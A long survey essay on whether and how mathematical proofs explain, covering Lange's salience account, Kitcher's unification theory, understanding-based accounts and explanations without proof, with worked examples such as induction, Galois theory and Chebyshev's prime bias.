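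Vivanco (2024), in *The Arbitrariness of Symmetry in Mathematical Proofs*, extends this kind of objection to geometry. The example is a trapezoid whose slanting sides are equally long, with two points marked on one of these sides and two at the same heights on the other. The two lines that join each upper point to the lower point on the opposite side have the same length. Lange explains this by folding the figure down the middle, so that one line lands on the other. He thinks that neither a proof with coordinates nor a proof in Euclid's style, which draws extra lines and compares triangles, explains it. Vivanco writes out both proofs and finds matching pairs of triangles in each. Every proof has to use the fact that the slanting sides are equal, so the symmetry is always there, and proofs differ only in how visible they make it.

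Lange could reply that a proof must do more than contain a symmetry, since he thinks an explanation has to pick out the feature responsible and treat the rest as irrelevant. But then he needs a test for whether a proof does this, and the test can't depend on how the proof is written up.

### The dispute over induction

Philosophers have disagreed, without offering much argument, about whether proofs by induction explain the theorems they prove. Philip Kitcher and James Robert Brown thought that they do, and Gila Hanna thought that they generally don't. In *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory*, Lange (2009) tried to settle the matter without relying on a theory of explanation. He assumed that the premises of an explanatory proof help to explain its conclusion, and that two facts can't each help to explain the other.

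His argument works for the sums of odd numbers. Call n good if the first n odd numbers add up to n². The usual induction shows that 1 is good, and that if n is good, so is n + 1. But one can also start from 5, which is good because 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25. The usual step then shows that 6, 7, 8 and so on are good. For the smaller numbers, if the first n odd numbers add up to n², taking away the last one, 2n − 1, leaves n² − 2n + 1, which is (n − 1)². So 4 is good, and then 3, 2 and 1.

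Lange argues as follows:

1. Suppose that the induction from 1 explains why every number is good. Then the fact that 1 is good helps to explain this, and so helps to explain why 5 is good.
2. The proof from 5 differs only in where it starts, so it must explain the theorem too.
3. In that case, the fact that 5 is good helps to explain why 1 is good.
4. Now each fact helps to explain the other, which is impossible. So neither proof explains the theorem.

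Since one can usually rewrite an induction in this way, Lange concludes that inductive proofs generally do not explain.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hoeltje and colleagues reject an assumption behind step 1, that a general truth explains its instances. One might hold instead that every number is good because 1 is good, 2 is good, and so on. Lange defends the assumption with an example from physics. Coulomb's law explains the strength of the electric field around a particular long charged wire by explaining a formula for the field around any such wire. Even without the assumption, the induction gets from 1 to 5 in four steps, so anyone who thinks each step explains the next case still gets a circular explanation.

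*Mathematical Induction And Explanation* (Baker 2010) rejects step 2. The proof from 5 deals separately with the numbers above and below 5, so it is more disjunctive than the ordinary induction and, as D'Alessandro puts it, perhaps less explanatory. But a proof that explains slightly less still explains something, so to avoid the circle Baker would have to show that the proof from 5 does not explain at all.

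Lange mentions another way to resist his argument. If 1 were prior to the other numbers, perhaps because they all somehow consist of 1s, then an induction from 1 would start in the right place and the proof from 5 would not. He doubts that 1 has this priority but gives no argument against it. The idea would suit Brown, who thinks the passage from n to n + 1 characterizes the natural numbers better than anything else.

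Dougherty (2017) argues in *What inductive explanations could not be* that the two proofs present the same explanation, so there is no important asymmetry between them. The circle needs two explanations, so Lange must assume a way of counting proofs, and Dougherty proposes a different one. If this is right, it makes no difference which number we start from, and the explanation must lie in the steps. Lange accepts something close to this, suggesting that the steps up and down could by themselves explain why either every number is good or none is.

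Vivanco offers a proof by induction that many people would find explanatory. It shows that a set of n things has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. A set of one thing has two subsets. Adding a new thing doubles the number, because each old subset can be kept as it is or have the new thing added to it. Vivanco sees this doubling as a symmetry that the proof and the theorem share, so on this view the proof meets Lange's own standard. Here too, most of the insight seems to come from the inductive step and very little from the first case.

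Lange is less strict about induction in his 2016 paper. An induction can also prove the theorem about three consecutive numbers. It checks 1 × 2 × 3 and then treats all the other triples alike, so Lange places it somewhere between an explanation and a proof that explains nothing. This is hard to reconcile with his argument about 5, because two facts can't explain each other even partly.

### Striking to whom?

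If explanation depends on what is salient, it depends partly on the audience. Lange accepts that extraterrestrials who found different features striking should also count different proofs as explanatory. But in *Explanatory Proofs and Grounding in Mathematics*, Lange (2025) denies that salience is merely subjective, because mathematicians in a given context generally agree about it. His theory is therefore neither purely externalist nor purely internalist. The audience determines which feature needs explaining, but whether a proof can derive that feature from something similar depends on the mathematics.

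Intellectual Mathematics' *Critique of Lange's theory of explanation* describes a case where the theory seems to imply that the wrong proof is the explanatory one. If one arrow runs from the origin to (a, b) and another from the origin to (c, d), then ac + bd equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Swapping the arrows changes neither expression. The standard textbook proof uses the law of cosines and treats the arrows alike, but the critic considers it algebraic hocus-pocus. The critic's own proof projects one arrow onto the other, which treats them differently but is easy to picture.

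Lange could answer that people are struck by the theorem's connection between ac + bd and lengths and angles, rather than by its symmetry. That seems plausible. But if we can decide what is striking after deciding which proof explains, no example could count against the theory. Lange insists that we can recognize salient features independently of which proof explains, but this is easier to believe in the coin example than in the arrows example.

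Maarefi (2025) objects that Lange's theory does not show how a theorem depends on the facts that explain it. His example is the fundamental theorem of algebra, that every non-constant polynomial with complex coefficients equals 0 somewhere. A short proof uses Liouville's theorem, according to which any bounded function that is differentiable on the whole complex plane must be constant. If a polynomial p were never 0, 1/p would be such a function, so p would be constant. Maarefi thinks Lange has to accept this proof as an explanation, although it treats Liouville's theorem as a black box.

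Lange replies that one fact can explain another even if nobody has explained the first. He also thinks the proof may be explanatory when we are struck by the theorem being special to the complex numbers. The theorem fails for the real numbers, where x² + 1 is never 0. Liouville's theorem fails there too, since 1/(x² + 1) stays between 0 and 1 without being constant.

Lange also has an example against explanation as dependence. If we write out the numbers from 1 to 99,999, the digit 7 appears exactly 50,000 times. This total presumably depends on how many 7s each number contains, so counting them number by number ought to explain it. Lange thinks that it explains nothing. A better proof adds 0 to the list and writes every number with five digits, from 00000 to 99999. The 100,000 numbers then have 500,000 digits, and each of the ten digits appears equally often, so 7 appears 50,000 times. The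 extra zeros show where the round number comes from, although the theorem is not about them. Maarefi thinks that the counting does explain a little, and that mathematical dependence involves more than a total depending on its parts. An externalist would still have to say what the total depends on according to the better proof.

### Questions that nobody had asked

Sometimes a feature becomes salient only because of a proof. One can prove that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 by pairing the first number with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on. If n is even, there are n/2 pairs, each adding up to n + 1. If n is odd, there are (n − 1)/2 such pairs, and the middle number, (n + 1)/2, is left over. Both cases simplify to the same formula. Nobody would have thought it remarkable that one formula covers odd and even numbers, but after seeing this proof one may wonder whether it was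 luck. Another proof, which writes the sum forwards and backwards and adds the two, shows that it was not, because it works the same way for odd and even n. Lange concludes that in this context the second proof explains the formula and the proof by cases does not.

The same thing can happen to Lange's example of a theorem with nothing to explain. The integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 20 − 20 + 4, so the first two terms cancel. They cancel because the integral of x³ from a to b is (b² − a²)(b² + a²)/4 and the integral of 5x is 5(b² − a²)/2, and these are equal whenever a² + b² = 10, which holds for 1 and 3. An externalist would say this was always part of why the integral equals 4. On Lange's account, it could not explain the result until someone noticed the cancellation and had something to ask about.

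## Explanation as unification and as understanding

Lange's theory gives the audience a part in explanation. Internalist accounts go further and make explanation itself depend on what people know or understand. They respond to the philosopher Michael Friedman's 1974 demand that a theory of explanation show how explanations produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this demand as a challenge to every theory of explanation. Friedman's own answer was that we understand the world better when we have to accept fewer facts without explanation. Philip Kitcher thought Friedman was nearly right but should have counted patterns of argument instead of facts.

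### Few patterns and many conclusions

For Kitcher, writing in 1989, an argument pattern is an argument with some of its terms replaced by letters. It comes with instructions for filling in the letters, and with notes on which lines are premises and how the other lines follow. Steiner's example, the proof that √2 is irrational, fits this pattern:

1. The exponent of P in N is odd.
2. For all positive whole numbers a and b, the exponent of P is even in a² and odd in N × b².
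3. So a² never equals N × b², and √N is not a fraction.

The instructions are to replace N with a whole number and P with a prime. Line 1 is a premise, line 2 follows from it by unique factorization, and line 3 follows from line 2. Replacing both letters with 2 gives the proof for √2, and replacing N with 12 and P with 3 gives the proof for √12.

Kitcher calls a pattern more stringent when it places more restrictions on the arguments that fit it. A pattern with no restrictions would fit every argument, so we could derive everything with that one pattern and learn nothing from it. At the other extreme, a pattern that fixed every word would fit only one argument.

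A systematization of the statements that a scientific community accepts is any set of arguments that derives some of them from others. Kitcher considers only valid arguments with accepted premises, and he doesn't allow patterns to be used selectively. If we explain the path of Mars in a certain way, and the same pattern gives an equally good derivation of the path of Venus, we have to accept that derivation too. A systematization is better if it reaches more conclusions, uses fewer patterns, and uses more stringent ones. Kitcher calls the best systematization the explanatory store, and an argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the store. He gives no formula for weighing the three factors and accepts that sometimes there may be no definite best systematization.

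So we can't tell whether a proof explains a theorem by examining the proof alone. We have to ask whether it belongs to the best way of organizing everything else we accept. One of Kitcher's examples is about groups, which are sets whose elements we can multiply, with (ab)c always equal to a(bc). The usual axioms also require an element 1, which leaves every element unchanged when multiplied by it, and an inverse for each element a, which gives 1 when multiplied by a. It follows that division has only one answer, because if ab = ac, multiplying both sides by the inverse of a gives b = c.

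If the set is finite, we can also argue in the opposite direction. Suppose we know only that multiplication is associative and that division never has two answers. Multiplying all the elements by a then gives a different result each time, so every element, including a itself, must appear among the results. Some element e therefore satisfies ae = a, and this e turns out to be the identity, 1. We can find inverses in the same way.

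Both derivations are valid, but Kitcher thinks that only the one from the usual axioms explains. He compares the other to deriving the height of a tower from the length of its shadow. The usual axioms also cover infinite groups, he argues, while the reverse derivation fails for infinite sets. For example, in the positive integers under addition, subtraction never has two answers, but the set contains neither 0 nor any negative numbers. Starting from unique division would therefore require different patterns for finite and infinite groups.

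Kitcher thus gives explanation a direction without asking what would have happened if a theorem had been false. But the direction comes from how we organize our knowledge. On his account, which reverses the externalist view, people come to see one fact as depending on another because the arguments they accept as explanations derive the first from the second. If mathematicians had only ever studied finite groups, his reason for preferring the usual group axioms would disappear.

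### A test on real closed fields

Since Kitcher's theory is about whole bodies of knowledge, it is hard to test on a single proof. In 2008, Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu tested it on three methods that apply throughout the theory of real closed fields. These are number systems in which we can do ordinary arithmetic and compare sizes, every positive number has a square root, and every polynomial of odd degree has a root. The real numbers are one example. Another is the real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and include √2 but not π.

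A simple theorem about these systems is that x² + bx + c = 0 has a solution exactly when b² − 4c is at least 0. The three methods would prove it as follows:

- **Decision procedure.** Alfred Tarski found a mechanical procedure that settles any statement about real closed fields, provided the statement uses only arithmetic, comparisons of size, logical words such as "and" and "not", and phrases like "for every number" and "there is a number". We can run it on the theorem and wait for the answer.
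- **Transfer.** Tarski also showed that if such a statement holds in one real closed field, it holds in all of them. So we can prove the theorem for the real numbers by looking at the curve y = x² + bx + c. Its lowest point is at height c − b²/4, and the curve meets the horizontal axis exactly when this height is at most 0. Tarski's result then extends the theorem to every other real closed field.
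- **Uniform proof.** We can rewrite the equation as (x + b/2)² = (b² − 4c)/4. In any real closed field, the numbers that are squares are exactly those that are at least 0, so the theorem holds in all of them for the same reason.

Gregory Brumfiel used only uniform proofs in his 1979 textbook on the subject. He rejected proofs by transfer because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, they "might logically prove a result, but they do not explain it", except for the real numbers. In the example, the argument about the curve relies on the real numbers having no gaps, but the real algebraic numbers do have gaps, such as the one at π. Tarski's result guarantees that the theorem still holds for them, but the argument about the curve doesn't show why.

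Hafner and Mancosu found that Kitcher's theory conflicts with Brumfiel's view of which methods explain. The decision procedure is a single pattern that yields every truth of the kind it covers, and it is stringent because it fixes every step. Uniform proofs need new ideas for new theorems, and so more patterns. If fewer patterns make for better explanation, the decision procedure should explain best.

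A defender of Kitcher could answer that the decision procedure works only for statements in a restricted language. The rest of algebra needs other patterns anyway, and if those also cover real closed fields, the procedure is redundant. This might rescue the theory, but it makes the value of Brumfiel's proofs depend on other parts of mathematics, whereas his complaint was about how a proof treats the particular theorem being proved.

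The philosopher Jamie Tappenden has raised the more general problem that the quality of the patterns matters as well as their number. Some patterns group facts in ways that mathematicians find natural and fruitful, while others group them artificially. Requiring patterns to be stringent excludes the empty ones, but a very stringent pattern can still fail to give insight, as the decision procedure seems to show.

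Joachim Frans defends a more modest role for unification in *Unificatory Understanding and Explanatory Proofs* (2020). He holds that a proof must provide understanding to explain, and that one way a single proof can do this is by showing that different results are instances of one pattern. His examples include the Pythagorean theorem and the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, where the column proof carries over to other sums. The test on real closed fields doesn't refute this version, because Frans doesn't require the best explanation to use the fewest patterns. But he gives up Kitcher's hope of defining explanation by unification alone.

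Not everyone agrees that unification produces understanding. *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* (2020) argues that views like Friedman's do not give an acceptable account of how the two are related. One worry is that the facts we start from, which in mathematics would be the axioms, remain unexplained however few they are, so it isn't obvious how they could make everything else intelligible.

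### Starting from understanding

Wilkenfeld (2014), in *Functional explaining*, instead defines explanations as whatever brings about understanding, under the right circumstances and in the right way. He thinks philosophers overlooked this option because, until recently, every account they had of understanding reduced it to a feeling.

Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who study how people learn mathematics, applied this idea to proofs. They use the psychological notion of a schema, a structure in long-term memory that lets us handle many pieces of information as one. For example, a chess player who knows an opening well remembers its variations and the resulting positions as a whole, without having to work them out move by move. According to D'Alessandro and Lehet's *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos hold that a person has understood something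 when they have stored a sufficiently well-organized schema of it in long-term memory.

To build a schema, we have to pick out the relevant information, hold it in working memory, and connect it with what we already know. Working memory can hold only a few items at a time and loses them within seconds unless we keep rehearsing them. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos therefore expect a typical explanatory proof to have three properties:

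- It directs the reader's attention to the parts that matter conceptually.
- It makes it easier to combine new and old information into coherent schemas.
- It reduces the risk of overloading working memory, for example by dividing the work between words and pictures.

They think this accounts for what earlier theories got right. Steiner's characterizing properties can remind readers of what they already know about an object, and Lange's salient features can show them where to look. Unifying two subjects merges two schemas into one. All of these make understanding more likely, but none of them is what makes a proof explanatory. The dot diagram that proves the formula for sums of odd numbers also fits this account, since readers can see some of the argument while they read the rest.

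D'Alessandro and Lehet agree that to explain is to produce understanding, a view they call noeticism. In their view, having an explanation of a fact means being in the right state of understanding about it, so a theorem or a diagram can explain in the same sense as a proof. But they deny that this state is a well-organized schema, and give an example on each side.

One is a curiosity about pocket calculators, whose keys 1 to 9 form a square. Choose a row, a column or a main diagonal, and type its three digits forwards and then backwards, as in 123321 or 951159. There are sixteen such numbers, and 37 divides all of them. The reason is that the digits along any line go up or down in equal steps, so we can write them as a, a + d and a + 2d. The whole number is then

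111,111a + 12,210d = 1221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. D'Alessandro and Lehet think that this fully explains the fact, although the reader ends up knowing almost nothing else about calculator numbers and has learned no new arithmetic. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos could say that the proof explains a little, because it adds a little to what we know. The reply to this is that the fact is trivial but the explanation is a good one.

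The other example is the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map on a plane so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a very large number of cases. Their proof draws on a century of organized knowledge about maps, and the experts who followed it had excellent schemas. Yet the graph theorist Paul Seymour still wanted to know what about planes makes four colors enough. D'Alessandro and Lehet conclude that knowing a lot about a subject makes having an explanation more likely but doesn't guarantee it, roughly as being rich makes owning a car more likely.

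Inglis and Mejía-Ramos might answer that the computer proof uses the experts' schemas without improving them. They say something similar about the long way of counting the 7s in the numbers up to 99,999, which only applies arithmetic that readers already know well. D'Alessandro and Lehet object that, on this view, a proof would stop being explanatory once we had mastered it. That consequence does seem wrong, because people go back to a good explanation and still find it explanatory.

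They propose that a piece of mathematics explains when it meets an explanatory objective, a demand for a certain kind of insight. They describe four overlapping families of objectives: seeing how different subjects connect, getting a clear intuitive grasp of something, finding out what depends on what, and removing the surprise from a striking fact. These families correspond roughly to theories that philosophers had offered as complete accounts, such as Kitcher's (the first family) and Lange's (the last).

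Some objectives are not questions about why a theorem is true. In the nineteenth century, Karl Weierstrass presented a function whose graph has no breaks but is so jagged that it has no slope at any point. According to D'Alessandro and Lehet, mathematicians puzzled by such functions wanted a clearer picture of the real numbers more than they wanted to know why the functions exist.

It is less clear what unites the four families. D'Alessandro and Lehet say that explanatory objectives share no single feature and are related only by family resemblance. This lets their theory accommodate nearly every example in the literature but also makes it hard to refute, since they can add another objective whenever a new kind of explanation turns up.

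### Different readers

If an explanation is whatever produces understanding, the same proof seems to explain a theorem to one person and not to another. The proof that √2 is irrational may help a student who knows about prime factorization understand the theorem. It won't help a child who has never heard of primes, and a number theorist may learn nothing new from it. But mathematicians usually call a proof explanatory without saying for whom.

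Inglis and Mejía-Ramos accept some of this variation. They suggest that experts who call an elementary proof explanatory are usually imagining a less experienced audience, as teachers do when they choose a proof for a class. But they also expect a good deal of agreement, because everyone's memory has the same basic structure and kinds of limits. D'Alessandro and Lehet likewise think that people's minds are much more alike than different, so most of us tend to gain understanding from the same sources. When mathematicians in one survey compared nine proofs, they largely agreed on which explained better.

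This reply is good but incomplete. A limited working memory would help explain why almost nobody finds a proof with a thousand cases illuminating. It does not help explain the case of the child and the number theorist, who differ in what they have learned, not in how their memories work. Shared psychology gives us reason to expect agreement among people with similar training, but much less reason to expect it between a modern algebraist and Euclid.

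D'Alessandro and Lehet add that people can be wrong about whether they have an explanation. They are free to choose an objective, but whether a proof meets it is a matter of fact. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in it eleven years later. However clear the proof had seemed to its readers, it had not shown them why the theorem is true. Still, whether a proof meets some objectives, such as giving a clear intuitive grasp, surely depends on who is reading it, though this may not be true of others, such as connecting two subjects.

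A proof might trace a theorem to exactly the facts on which it depends, but take a billion lines and be impossible to shorten. An externalist can say that it explains the theorem even though nobody will ever understand it. For Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, it explains the theorem to no one. If a computer checked the proof, we would learn only that the theorem is true.

D'Alessandro and Lehet say that noeticists can identify an explanation with information that actually produces understanding, typically would produce it, or merely could. The billion lines fail the first two definitions if the understanding has to be people's. Under the third, whether they count as an explanation depends on whose understanding matters, since a mind with a far larger memory, perhaps a machine's, might be able to take them in.

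Kitcher's definition does not require anyone to read the proof. The billion lines belong to the explanatory store if they follow a pattern that the best systematization uses, and people can know a pattern without following every argument that fits it. Suppose a computer applies the pattern for square roots to a number with a billion digits. Nobody could read all the divisions showing that some prime has an odd exponent, but anyone who knew the pattern would understand why the square root is irrational.

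## Explanations that are not proofs

In *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, D'Alessandro argues that many mathematical explanations don't rely on an explanatory proof. He calls the opposite view proof chauvinism and thinks philosophers since Steiner have mostly taken it for granted.

His evidence is what mathematicians write. Eli Maor, in a book on the Pythagorean theorem, states without proof that a whole number is the sum of two squares exactly when every prime of the form 4n + 3 appears an even number of times in its factorization. Maor adds that this theorem explains why 12 is not the sum of two squares. Since 12 = 2² × 3, the prime 3 appears only once. Other mathematicians say that complex analysis explains why the infinite series 1 − x² + x⁴ − … equals the function 1/(1 + x²) only for x between −1 and 1, although the function's graph is smooth at both ends. The function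 becomes infinite at i and −i, which are both at distance 1 from 0, and a series of this kind can't converge farther from 0 than the nearest such point.

One could object that these writers have an explanatory proof in mind and just don't mention it. D'Alessandro answers that they would then normally point out what is explanatory about the proof, and they don't. This is a good answer for the proof of Maor's theorem. But the fact about 12 also follows from the theorem by a one-line deduction, and without it we wouldn't see what the theorem has to do with 12. So the example shows that we can explain a fact with a theorem whose proof we have never seen, but not that we can explain it without deduction.

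Not every such deduction explains its conclusion, either. D'Alessandro notes that being told that odd numbers in general are divisible by a prime doesn't teach us why 9 is. He gives no test for which theorems explain, although on his later work with Lehet, they would be the ones that produce the right kind of understanding.

### Galois's criterion

D'Alessandro's main example is Galois's work on polynomial equations. A solution "in radicals" is a formula that uses only the equation's coefficients, ordinary arithmetic, and square roots, cube roots and so on. Mathematicians found such formulas for equations of the third and fourth degree in the sixteenth century, and Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no such formula exists for the fifth. Galois then found a criterion for whether an equation of any degree can be solved in radicals.

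Galois theory concerns permutations, or rearrangements, of an equation's solutions. If the coefficients are rational, the equation's Galois group consists of the permutations that preserve every relation between the solutions that we can write with rational numbers and arithmetic. Finite groups break down into pieces that don't break down any further, and a group is called solvable if the size of every piece is a prime number. By Galois's criterion, an equation has a solution in radicals exactly when its group is solvable. For the general equation of degree n, whose coefficients are letters, the group contains all the permutations of the n solutions.

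| Degree | Permutations | Sizes of the pieces | Is there a general formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | yes |
| 4 | 24 | 2, 3, 2, 2 | yes |
| 5 | 120 | 2, 60 | no |

Pincock took the explanation to be Galois's proof that the fifth-degree equation has no formula. But in the passages that D'Alessandro collects, mathematicians credit Galois's theorems, or his theory as a whole, and never mention a proof. D'Alessandro also cites the historian Leo Corry, who describes Galois's proofs as obscure and full of gaps. If only a good proof can explain, Galois explained very little, and the explanation came at some unknown later date when somebody filled the gaps. An incomplete proof does seem able to show the main reason for a result, but accepting this means giving up the view that only a good proof can explain, because an argument with gaps is not yet a proof.

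Lange thinks that Galois's proof explains the result and Abel's does not, because only Galois traces the lack of a formula to some other difference between the fifth degree and the lower ones. D'Alessandro replies that Abel does this too. Abel's proof uses a theorem by Augustin-Louis Cauchy about how many values an expression can take when we permute the solutions in it. With four solutions a, b, c and d, the expression ab + cd takes exactly three values, which lets us reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. With five solutions, no expression takes exactly three or four values, which seems to be the kind of difference Lange asks for.

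### Explanatory if true

Lange, in *Because Without Cause*, agrees that theorems can explain. For example, d'Alembert's theorem explains why the non-real solutions came in conjugate pairs in every polynomial equation with real coefficients that we have tried. But Lange thinks a theorem can explain its instances only if it has what he calls a common proof, which starts from something all the cases share and treats them in the same way. Otherwise the cases might be true for separate reasons, and the theorem would only be a list of them.

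One of D'Alessandro's two objections is that many theorems explain facts that are not instances of them. For example, the factorization x⁴ − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)(x² + 1) explains why the four solutions of x⁴ = 1 have different algebraic properties (i is a solution of x² + 1 = 0, but 1 is not). This difference is not a special case of the factorization, so Lange's condition doesn't apply.

The other objection is that mathematicians call some statements explanatory before anyone can prove them. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that, for some problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but can't find one quickly. The set cover problem is to cover n things with as few of the available sets as possible. A fast method known since 1979 uses at most about ln n times the smallest possible number of sets, and if P ≠ NP, no fast method does better. The computer scientist William Gasarch lists this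 among the facts that P ≠ NP would help explain.

A second example is a conjecture that Hugo Hadwiger made in 1943 about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. If joined points must have different colors, a graph of t + 1 points that are all joined to each other needs t + 1 colors. Hadwiger conjectured that we can turn any graph that needs more than t colors into such a graph by deleting points and lines and merging joined points. For t = 4 this is equivalent to the four-color theorem. Seymour was looking for the "real" reason for that theorem, and discusses Hadwiger's conjecture as a natural candidate. D'Alessandro argues that nobody could guess whether the conjecture had a common proof, and that learning it had none would not change anyone's mind about its explanatory value.

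I am not needed to settle the conjecture to doubt this last claim.

Suppose the first proof of Hadwiger's conjecture took the four-color theorem as a premise and worked up from there to larger numbers of colors. It would then be strange to cite the conjecture as the reason why four colors are enough. So the proof matters in at least one way, since it must not rely on the fact we want to explain, though this is a weaker condition than Lange's. When mathematicians say a conjecture would explain something, they may also be partly betting that it has a good proof.

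One compromise is that theorems explain specific facts, while only proofs explain general theorems. D'Alessandro doubts that we can separate specific facts from general theorems. For example, the fact that a circle crosses the horizontal axis at most twice is general because it covers every circle, but it is also a very special case of a theorem about polynomials.

### Where a proof breaks down

Mathematicians also explain things with arguments they never meant as proofs. D'Alessandro describes an example about derivatives that Lange has studied. The derivative of a function at a point is the slope of its graph there. If we add finitely many functions, the derivative of the sum is the sum of the derivatives, but with infinitely many functions this can fail.

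For example, let gₙ(x) = x/(1 + n²x²), and let f₁ = g₁ and fₙ = gₙ − gₙ₋₁ for n ≥ 2. The first N of the functions fₙ add up to g_N, because all the other terms cancel. For any fixed x, g_N(x) approaches 0 as N grows, so the infinite sum is 0 everywhere and its derivative at 0 is 0. But every gₙ has slope 1 at 0, because the denominator is close to 1 there. So f₁ has derivative 1 at 0, all the other fₙ have derivative 1 − 1 = 0, and the derivatives add up to 1.

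This proves that the rule can fail, but doesn't explain why it matters that there are infinitely many functions. To see why, we can look for the step in the proof for finite sums that doesn't hold for infinite ones.

The slope of f between 0 and a nearby point h is (f(h) − f(0))/h. If the derivative at 0 is L, then for any margin of error there is a distance δ such that this slope is within the margin of L whenever h is within δ of 0. For a sum of k functions, we allow each slope a kth of the total margin. Each function then has its own δ, and we choose the smallest. Within that distance, every slope is within its share of the margin, so the sum of the slopes is within the total margin of the sum of the derivatives.

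With infinitely many functions we can still share out the margin, by allowing the first function half of it, the next a quarter, and so on. But infinitely many δs need not include a smallest one. They can get as close to 0 as we like, and then no distance works for all the functions. In our example, the slope of the first N functions added together is

g_N(h)/h = 1/(1 + N²h²),

which is within ½ of 1 only if h is at most 1/N away from 0. For ten functions, δ can be at most 1/10, and for a thousand it can be at most 1/1000. For all of them together, no positive distance is small enough.

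On Lange's view, this argument explains because it matches what is striking. We are struck by the difference between finite and infinite sums, and the argument shows another difference between them that affects whether the rule holds. It doesn't prove that the rule fails, because a different proof might have worked where this one didn't. In fact, the rule holds for many infinite sums, including x + x² + x³ + … when x is between −1 and 1.

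A better reason to accept the explanation is that repairing the broken step restores the theorem. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* describes such repairs to a similar argument, Cauchy's attempt to show that an infinite sum of continuous functions is continuous. Philipp von Seidel saw that the argument works if the sums approach their limit uniformly, meaning at a common rate for all points. A later repair requires a single distance to work for all the partial sums. So the missing common distance is not just a defect in one way of writing the proof.

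Our calculation with 1/N proves that the rule fails in this example. The more general argument, about why finite sums are safe and infinite ones may not be, doesn't prove that the rule fails, but it still explains something to people who already know from an example that it can. Without the example, the argument would only be a reason to doubt the rule for infinite sums.

### Explaining ahead of proof

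The infinite sum supports the claim that an argument can explain a fact without proving it, if we have already established the fact another way. It doesn't support the stronger claim that such an argument can explain a fact nobody has established yet, as some heuristic arguments about networks would have to do. We can test both claims on a pattern in the prime numbers.

Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The two kinds are equally common in the long run, in the sense that the ratio of their counts approaches 1. But Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, quote an 1853 letter in which Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that there seem to be more primes of the form 4n + 3. Their lead is small but persistent. The primes of the form 4n + 1 first get ahead at 26,861, and they lose the lead almost at once because 26,863 is a prime of the form 4n + 3.

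A heuristic argument explains this. Bernhard Riemann's work suggests that a count of primes follows a simple formula most closely when it also counts the square of a prime as ½, its cube as ⅓, and so on. Suppose this weighted count is split evenly between the two remainders. The square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1, since (2k + 1)² = 4(k² + k) + 1. The squares of odd primes therefore all have the form 4n + 1, so there must be more primes of the form 4n + 3 to balance them. The expected lead is about half the number of odd primes up to √x, because those are the odd primes whose squares are at most x.

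| x | Primes 4n + 3 | Primes 4n + 1 | Actual lead | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 80 | 7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 619 | 609 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 4,808 | 4,783 | 25 | 32 |

The argument also works for other divisors. Squares that are not multiples of 3 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so primes of the form 3n + 2 should usually lead those of the form 3n + 1. They do, and they first lose the lead at 608,981,813,029. The squares of primes other than 2 and 5 end in 1 or 9, so primes ending in 3 or 7 should be slightly more common. Up to a million, Granville and Martin count 19,665 primes ending in 3 and 19,621 ending in 7, against 19,617 ending in 1 and 19,593 ending in 9.

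These counts are established facts, and the squares seem to explain them, so the primes support the weaker claim too. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes hands infinitely often. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated how often each side is ahead, giving each x a weight of 1/x, so that the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 count about as much as those from 10,000 to 100,000. According to *Chebyshev's bias for composite numbers with restricted prime divisors*, they found that 4n + 3 leads 99.59% of the time and 3n + 2 leads 99.90% of the time. *Biases in the Shanks-Renyi Prime Number Race* adds that they found no bias between two remainders when both or neither are remainders of squares, as the heuristic argument suggests.

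Their calculation relied on two unproved assumptions about the zeros of certain functions. These zeros control how the lead swings back and forth. The first assumption was the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that the relevant zeros all lie on one line. The second was that there are no simple numerical relations between their heights. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with the AI system Claude, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for these functions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) describes how the proof first appeared as about 17 million lines written for a proof checker. The proof turned one of the two assumptions into a theorem but didn't change the argument about squares. If that argument explains the bias now, it seems to have done so already when both assumptions were unproved.

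But the heuristic argument could also have misled people. In 1962 Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán conjectured that, with every x counted equally, the share of numbers at which 4n + 3 leads approaches 100%. According to *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021), Jerzy Kaczorowski refuted this on the assumption of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, anyone who had used the squares to explain why the share approaches 100% would have been explaining something false. They couldn't have discovered this from the heuristic argument, because it estimates the average lead and not the size of the swings around it. An argument can therefore give the right reason for a fact before anyone has established the fact, but until someone does, we can't be sure there is anything to explain.

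## Whether the distinction is real

All the accounts so far start from examples where one proof seems to explain a theorem and another does not. Some philosophers think these examples show much less than they seem to. In 1987 Resnik and Kushner argued that no proof is explanatory in itself. In their view, a proof can only answer a particular why-question, and what counts as an answer depends on who is asking and what they already know.

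The sums of odd numbers are an example. Someone who notices that the totals so far are squares might ask why the next one must be a square too, and the proof by induction answers that. Someone else might ask what odd numbers have to do with squares, and the proof that arranges dots in a square seems to answer that better. On this view, we can't say which proof explains the theorem without saying which question it should answer.

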